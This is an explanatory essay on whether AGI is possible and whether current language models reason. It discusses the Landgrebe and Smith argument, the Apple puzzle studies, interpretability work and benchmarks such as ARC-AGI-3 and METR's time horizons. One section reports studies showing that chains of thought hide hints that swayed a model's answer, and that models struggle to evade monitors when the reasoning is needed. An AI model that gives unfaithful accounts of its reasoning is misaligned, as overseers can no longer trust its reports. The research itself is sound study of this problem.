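Topper draws another argument from Dreyfus. A soap bubble takes the shape with the smallest surface area without calculating anything, while a computer may need a lot of work to find that shape. If brains produce intelligence in a similar way, reproducing it on a computer could take far too much computation. Topper later decided that the argument fails. The success of neural networks is some evidence that the amount of computation is manageable, at least for the things they do well.

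Fodor's defenders can point out that a working system is not an explanation. Nobody wrote the procedure a language model uses to select what is relevant, and some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. But Fodor also thought there was no good reason to expect a digital computer to reason this way. Some digital computers now often pick out what matters in situations that nobody described to them in advance, which is at least a partial reason to expect it.

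### A claim of mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that the human brain is a complex system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. They also argue that a machine cannot learn human intelligence from data, because people live among complex systems, including each other.

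Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system with seven features, which Simon (2023) lists in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The system's parts and boundaries change, different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. It runs on a supply of energy that keeps it from settling down, its behaviour depends on context, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which matters most for learning.

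A process is ergodic if the average over one very long history equals the average over all the histories that could have happened:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

- X(t) is whatever you are measuring, at time t.
- The left side is its average over a single history of length T.
- E[X] is its average over all possible histories, each weighted by its probability.

One fair die thrown a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million fair dice thrown once each.

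Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from Ole Peters as an example of a non-ergodic process. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of these two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is equivalent to multiplying it by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

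If you start with £100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is more than £13,000, but a player who has won exactly half the rounds has 52p. A few extremely lucky players account for most of the average.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the usual theory of why training works. Training looks for a program f that has a small average error on n past examples:

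R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input in example i, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ measures how bad the program's answer is. Developers want a small expected error on new cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. With enough examples, a small error in training is good evidence of a small error later, provided the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. But a program that predicts journey times across a city may be accurate for years and then fail when a bridge closes.

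Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so some new cases will always fall outside the distribution the training data came from. Success in training therefore doesn't guarantee success on future cases. They conclude that no amount of data would be an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces.

### Does non-ergodic mean unlearnable?

The gamble suggests that it does not. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rules never change, so anyone who records a few hundred rounds can learn the two multipliers and their odds, and work out that playing is a bad idea.

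A simpler example shows the same thing. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Averaged over all possible histories, half the tosses are heads, but the share of heads in any one history will almost certainly settle at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after 20 tosses you would almost certainly know which coin it was.

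Landgrebe and Smith accept that their gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on that lack of regularity, and showing that a process is non-ergodic does not show that it is irregular. Complex systems can have plenty of regularity. The weather is a standard example of a complex system, and forecasts for tomorrow are usually good. Simon mentions NASA's DART mission, which hit an asteroid and changed its path, even though the equations for several bodies pulling on each other generally have no exact solution.

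The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove the argument's conclusion that success is impossible. A program that did well in training may do badly if the future differs from the past, but it may also do well, depending on what has changed and what the program learned.

Besides, a fixed program can adapt. "Bet on the side that has come up more often" is a single rule, and it works for both coins because the bet depends on what has happened. Similarly, a language model's output depends on its prompt, so it can solve a puzzle about made-up words that it has never seen. Developers can also retrain a model when the world changes. A program would still fail, as a person would, if nothing in its training or current input hinted at a change.

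### People in the same world

People, like machines, learn from the past and live in a world that keeps changing, and this is the main difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith. They answer that intelligence, as they define it, needs no preparation. But people have had a lot of preparation. A teacher who deals well with a new kind of disruption has usually dealt with many other kinds, and evolution prepared her brain long before that. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith must also accept that some physical process lets people cope with new situations, so they would need to show that no machine could do something equivalent.

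Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) questions whether people cope all that well. People can't tell whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. The paper argues that people don't master complex systems but get by with rules of thumb, which computers can use too.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument Simon criticises is not theirs, and agreed that it is flawed. They think the mistake is to regard the mind as a kind of computer. Even if the mind is not a computer, a computer might achieve the same results in a different way.

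An AGI would not have to copy anyone's brain. Simon's review compares brains to hurricanes. Forecasters may be unable to predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, an AGI would need only human-level intelligence. His later article gives the example of 1980s drum machines, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but still made music.

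In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof could make them, but human drivers aren't that reliable. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do might be good enough.

They answered that their argument does not demand a perfect model, because nobody can model how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, exactly or approximately. This reasonably describes how little scientists understand about parrots, but engineers do not always need such a theory. For example, developers trained networks to write fluent text without first working out how people do it.

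Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof about AGI. They mostly show that current mathematics cannot fully model complex systems. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the claim that no such revolution will come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

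Other reviewers have been more impressed. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls the book's argument perhaps the strongest yet made against AGI. Simon doubts that the argument succeeds but finds it original and agrees with much of what the book says about the limits of current systems. A more modest version of the argument, that doing well on past examples does not ensure that a system will do well when the world changes, is hard to dispute.

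Researchers can also test Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any long passage is new and machines have written new mathematical proofs. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, and that they mean new kinds of situation. Testing that version requires tasks whose rules neither the system nor its developers have seen.

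## Do current language models reason, or do they repeat patterns?

Developers train language models on much of what people have written, so even a new problem may resemble thousands in the training data. A model can answer the new problem correctly because of that resemblance. To find out how often this happens, researchers have altered familiar problems, made them longer, and traced what happens inside the network.

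### Parrots and procedures

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper was about the costs and biases of ever larger models, but "stochastic parrots" became a common name for them. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) describes a debate polarised between people who dismiss the models as stochastic parrots and people who see them as a breakthrough towards general AI.

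A language model could repeat patterns without repeating whole sentences. It could store a huge number of templates, such as one for school problems about sharing fruit, and fill in the details. The rival hypothesis is that training produces procedures that work whatever the details are. For example, there are too many possible sums for a network to memorise, so a network trained to predict the answers may do better by learning to add.

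Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that optimising for a simple goal can produce a complicated solution. Natural selection, for instance, favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced human brains. Keller and Eisenmann therefore reject the common argument that a system trained only to predict text can only have memorised it.

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations:

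| | Stored patterns | Inference procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Altered problems | Accuracy falls as the details become less familiar | Accuracy holds if the logic stays the same |
| Longer problems | Accuracy falls beyond the lengths common in training | Accuracy falls only as small slips add up |
| Inside the network | The question leads straight to the answer | The network works out intermediate results and uses them |

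A model could also use templates for some problems and procedures for others.

### Changing the details

GSM8K is a well-known collection of school mathematics problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions, by up to about nine percentage points.

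Mirzadeh and colleagues then added remarks that should not change the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across problems of this kind, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by more than 65 for the worst-affected model. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns.

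The evidence from changing names and numbers has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats that comparison with 20 models and finds a statistically significant effect in only eight. Part of the effect in those eight may come from larger numbers in the new versions, which make the arithmetic harder. The stored-pattern hypothesis does not predict that a model will set up the right sum and then add wrongly.

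The kiwi result is harder to dismiss. But textbook questions seldom include pointless details, so a reader might reasonably assume that the kiwis' small size affects the answer. Some of the other added remarks are similarly ambiguous, and the test is fair only when the remark clearly cannot matter.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar dispute about reasoning over other people's beliefs. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often failed to recognise that the person would now know about the popcorn. This suggests that the model was repeating a pattern, although a later study found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what the change implied, such as that people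 can see into a transparent bag. The models had failed to use a fact about the world, and reasoned better about beliefs once the prompt stated it.

Disguising a problem completely is a stricter test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three language models planning problems written in a formal language, in which a solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names with obscure ones, all three models did worse, though the drop was smaller than in earlier models. The models evidently got some help from the names' meanings, which a conventional planner doesn't use, but they could also solve many problems without that help.

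### What written steps make possible

Suppose someone hides food under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. To know where the food ends up, you have to follow the swaps in order. This is difficult for a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, because it processes text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer can compare many words at once, but the number of calculations that can build on one another doesn't grow with the number of swaps.

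In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains by writing out intermediate steps. For an input of length n, and assuming that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, they showed that:

- With no written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Most experts believe that following the five cups is not in this class, though nobody has proved it.
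- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can follow the cups, or any other process that moves between a fixed number of states.
- With a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, it can solve every problem in the class P, which contains the tractable yes-or-no problems.

The gain comes from using the text as memory. After each swap, the model writes down which cup the food is under, and it needs only that note to handle the next swap. This result shows what a transformer could do if its numbers had the right values, but does not guarantee that training will find them. It also concerns what happens as problems grow, so a large network may manage a short chain without writing anything. In a January 2026 blog post that *Think Fast* (2026) cites, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models can link two or three facts this way.

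The difference is clear on longer chains. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on problems that require combining statements of equivalence, such as "A is equivalent to B" and "B is equivalent to C". DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model was wrong on more than 90% of the largest problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without its reasoning mode, was wrong on about 22%. The error rate of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 rose slightly as the chains lengthened but stayed below 1%. Each link is trivial, so these models differ mostly in whether they can keep track of their place in the chain.

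### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from another group at Apple, presents the best-known evidence that reasoning models also break down. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

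To move n disks, you move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The researchers had each model attempt each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. On medium-sized ones, reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks.

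Two further results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write shorter chains of thought, although it had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help either, even though the model then only had to follow instructions.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three objections. The most straightforward concerned a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every failure to solve these versions against the models.

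Lawsen also argued that models chose to cut long answers short. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the first point and dropped the larger river crossings, but noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also had a good answer to the point about length. At about 10 tokens a move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and the models typically made their first error after about 40 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. The program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have reproduced it from memory.

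### Do small slips explain the collapse?

A different reply, from researchers at the drug company Pfizer, is that one mistake spoils the whole answer. The Decoder's *Researchers push back on Apple study* reports their calculation that a model with 99.99% accuracy on each move would have less than a 45% chance of finishing a puzzle with thousands of moves. If every move has the same chance p of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is p multiplied by itself once for each move:

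| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | Almost 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

A sudden collapse can therefore happen without a sudden change in ability. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this reasoning, because it predicts abrupt failure even in a solver that applies the right method with occasional slips.

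Still, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Apple results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been equally likely to go wrong on every move, and typically went wrong after about 40, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. It almost always solved it, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

One possible reason is that a long record of earlier moves gets in the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this by giving each move to a fresh copy of a model, which received only the information needed for that move. Several copies voted, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of accepting the right answer is:

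1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the system makes a mistake about once in 970,000 moves, and with k at 4 about once in 96 million. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Small models without reasoning training were good enough. However, the researchers had already divided the task into steps, so the result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure with outside help but doesn't show that they can devise one.

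Voting works only if the voters make different mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition roughly held in the Tower of Hanoi but not in a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. In the checkers puzzle, the models were almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, which differed from model to model. When the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini look several moves ahead and compared its overlapping predictions, it could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, up from 11.

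The models had the winning strategy in their prompts, so something other than planning caused their errors. The errors recurred at the same positions, so they were not random slips. Each model also had its own blind spots, which a solver applying one general rule everywhere should not have. On this puzzle, the models therefore seem to have relied partly on what particular positions looked like.

Other replications have also produced evidence for both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. But it solved river crossings with 100 pairs and room for four people in the boat. That puzzle is simpler than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, repeating the same two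 moves. The same model struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works.

In the tests by Utsho and colleagues, newer models failed at different points on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logical satisfiability problems up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most of the others began to fail at the third. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level, and Gemini 3 Pro got furthest on a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. If language models shared a single limit on how far they can reason, we would expect them to fail at more similar points.

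### Does reward training add abilities?

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones mainly in that developers have rewarded them for correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested what this training adds by comparing models before and after it. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The rewarded models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given enough attempts, often a few hundred.

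If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes good solutions more likely but does not add any that the original model could never have found. It may even remove some that the original model could find, by concentrating on a few successful approaches.

Other results count against this as a general rule. Shojaee and colleagues gave ordinary and reasoning models equal amounts of computation. Ordinary models allowed repeated attempts did about as well as reasoning models on a standard mathematics benchmark, but the reasoning models still did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reported that after much longer training, a model could solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

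The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in a sense it could already produce every proof. But raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 100-step solution from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3, which is a new ability for anyone who needs the answer. And if Yue and colleagues are right that the original models could already find these solutions, learning to predict text must have taught them much more than the word "parrot" suggests.

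### Inside the network

A model can answer correctly by following a procedure or by drawing on a good enough store of patterns. Its answers alone don't show which it did, but researchers can look at what the network computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have learned a direct link between the two cities.

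The researchers built a second network that approximated the first but used parts that were easier to interpret, called features. Each feature tends to become active for a recognisable topic. The researchers traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". The Dallas features also led to "Austin" directly.

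To check whether the middle step affected the answer, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is like changing a premise, but inside the network. The answer changed as it should when the intermediate conclusion changed, which is what reasoning involves under the definition used here.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. The features for the last digit were also active in quite different texts, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. A store of memorised sums would not explain this reuse, though the part that handles 6 and 9 may itself be a small memorised table. The model seems to combine remembered facts into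 a procedure, much as a person uses the times tables to do long multiplication.

This is strong evidence, but only about a few short examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it would be much harder to apply to a chain of thought thousands of words long.

### Do the written steps show the real ones?

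When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The model had not used this method, but people explain addition this way in the text it learned from.

Tests with hints show that chains of thought can be misleading too. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples arranged so that the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 points. Their explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

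Reasoning models mention such influences more often, but not reliably. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models on questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had suggested a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

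A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so its chain of thought need not mention the hint. But the model has to write steps down when it needs the text as memory, as it would to track a long series of swapped cups. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models revealed their use of a hint much more reliably when using it took several steps. As models become able to do more steps without writing, their chains of thought will be able to leave out more.

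A system may have reasoned even if it explains its reasoning inaccurately. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People strongly preferred the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Their explanations were poor evidence of how they chose, but that doesn't mean the shoppers never reason.

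### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

Language models also share some of our logical errors. People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. One example is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since cows need water too and aren't flowers. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models make the same mistake. Like people, the models also did better on Wason's card puzzle when the rule being tested made sense in everyday life.

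We would expect this from a system that learned from human writing. People who make these errors still reason, so the errors don't show that models only match patterns.

Current language models only partly match people's judgments. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on common sense, including questions about blame and other people's intentions. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that a model's average answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's. The best model scored 0.59 on the text experiments, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.93 against each other. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the scores measure how closely models resemble people more than how well they reason.

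Critics often point to tasks that people can do and models can't. These comparisons are fair only if people and models get comparable preparation. Lappin describes an experiment with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which "holds" has to agree with "man". Several small language models did worse than chance on these, and people generally do better. But only the people had received instructions. When Lampinen put just two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and a larger one did better on almost every type of sentence.

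The Tower of Hanoi is a poor example for critics for a different reason. Gary Marcus, who regards the Apple study as very damaging to language models, concedes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He replies that we invented computers to get long, tedious problems right. That is a good reason not to trust a language model with such a problem unless it can run a program, but it concerns reliability rather than whether the model reasons, since a person who loses track at the fortieth move has usually been reasoning up to then.

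A failure is evidence against reasoning when it shows that the model's conclusion did not depend on the reasons for it. The errors in the small kiwis problem are such evidence where the remark is clearly irrelevant, and so are the mistakes a model keeps making on certain checker positions despite having the rule. The Texas experiment is evidence that models reason, and so are the new mathematical proofs, which were not in any existing collection of proofs. Together, these results suggest that current models do reason but also fall back on familiar patterns, often without any sign of it in what they write.

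Perfect reliability would not settle whether a model reasons, either. Marcus points out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957. A program written only for that puzzle can solve it for any number of disks without error, but it could not answer a question about kiwis.

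## How general are current systems, and is any of them an AGI?

Current models can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, so they are clearly not narrow in the way Simon's program for the Tower of Hanoi was. It is harder to establish whether they are as broad as people. The most informative recent evidence comes from puzzle games, long software tasks and a simulated robot.

### Games without instructions

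ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In one, some controls lengthen or shorten coloured parts and another rotates them. The player has to discover this by trying the controls, then guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games require only the basic knowledge people seem to have from birth. That restriction comes from Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people could solve all of them.

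The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level, compared with the median for people who completed it, so pressing every button until something works earns few points. A typical person scores well below full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Until recently, models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

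A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can see and remember. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
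|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning usually helped when the model lost its earlier thoughts, but made almost no difference when it kept them. OpenAI had seen the reason in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game again on every move and spent much less time on each move once it kept its earlier thoughts. Astra also improved greatly with reasoning switched off, so some of the gain probably came from having a better record of the game.

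The gap between the two scores is mainly evidence about memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly stresses that the same network produced both scores, but nothing about the second harness is specific to these games, so the model still had to work out the rules. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason.

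Memory still matters for generality. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, though this is stricter than the test people took, because people kept their memories between moves. The second harness provides only limited memory. It preserves what the model works out during a game but does not change the network, so the model will not remember the game next month unless someone saves the record and gives it back.

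With its reasoning retained and its reasoning effort set to the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. The result is impressive by Chollet's standard, which rewards learning from little experience, but the action count leaves out the enormous amount of training Astra had before the games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

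### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of task they can complete, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

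- t is the time the task takes a human expert.
- h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.
- β (beta) describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model will complete about 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, and the model may finish it in far less time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,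 2026) reported that models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

These figures are imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. The November update added longer tasks. The horizon is also problematic as a measure of general ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so a model with twice the horizon is not twice as capable in any wider sense.

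In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that skill at software does not show that a model can watch a new film and discuss the plot. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences, among them that a program can score every task and that no task involves dealing with other agents.

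Data from real work suggest that this tidiness matters a great deal. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of tasks of that length without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%. So on OpenAI's own research, the length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most, far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice, although OpenAI's figure for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI's and METR's measures are not strictly comparable, since a task in a working laboratory often depends on things that only the staff know, but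 an employee has to cope with that too.

The same agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing software that runs finished models for users. Models also did poorly when METR gave them tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

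The way developers train the models probably explains this pattern. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and training can reward the correct ones. Nobody has a similar way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

### The piano and the washing machine

Models' abilities are even more uneven when they have to control a body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine language models on a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. A model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a room with a new layout and lighting.

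GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models could walk the robot through a warehouse without moving a package. But they got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine, although few people who can add on an abacus would struggle with either task.

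Grasping was the main problem. When the models did move a box to a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions described it as fragile.

Some of this may be due to the controls. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software. With new software that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. As with ARC-AGI-3, the first result understated the model's ability. But for practical work such as washing dishes, an employer needs the whole system to work, including the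 controls.

According to R&D World, OpenAI's Brockman has called current models "very jagged", meaning they are superhuman at many tasks but cannot do some basic ones.

### What a high score can hide

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from public projects. The best models scored about 80% on it, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it.

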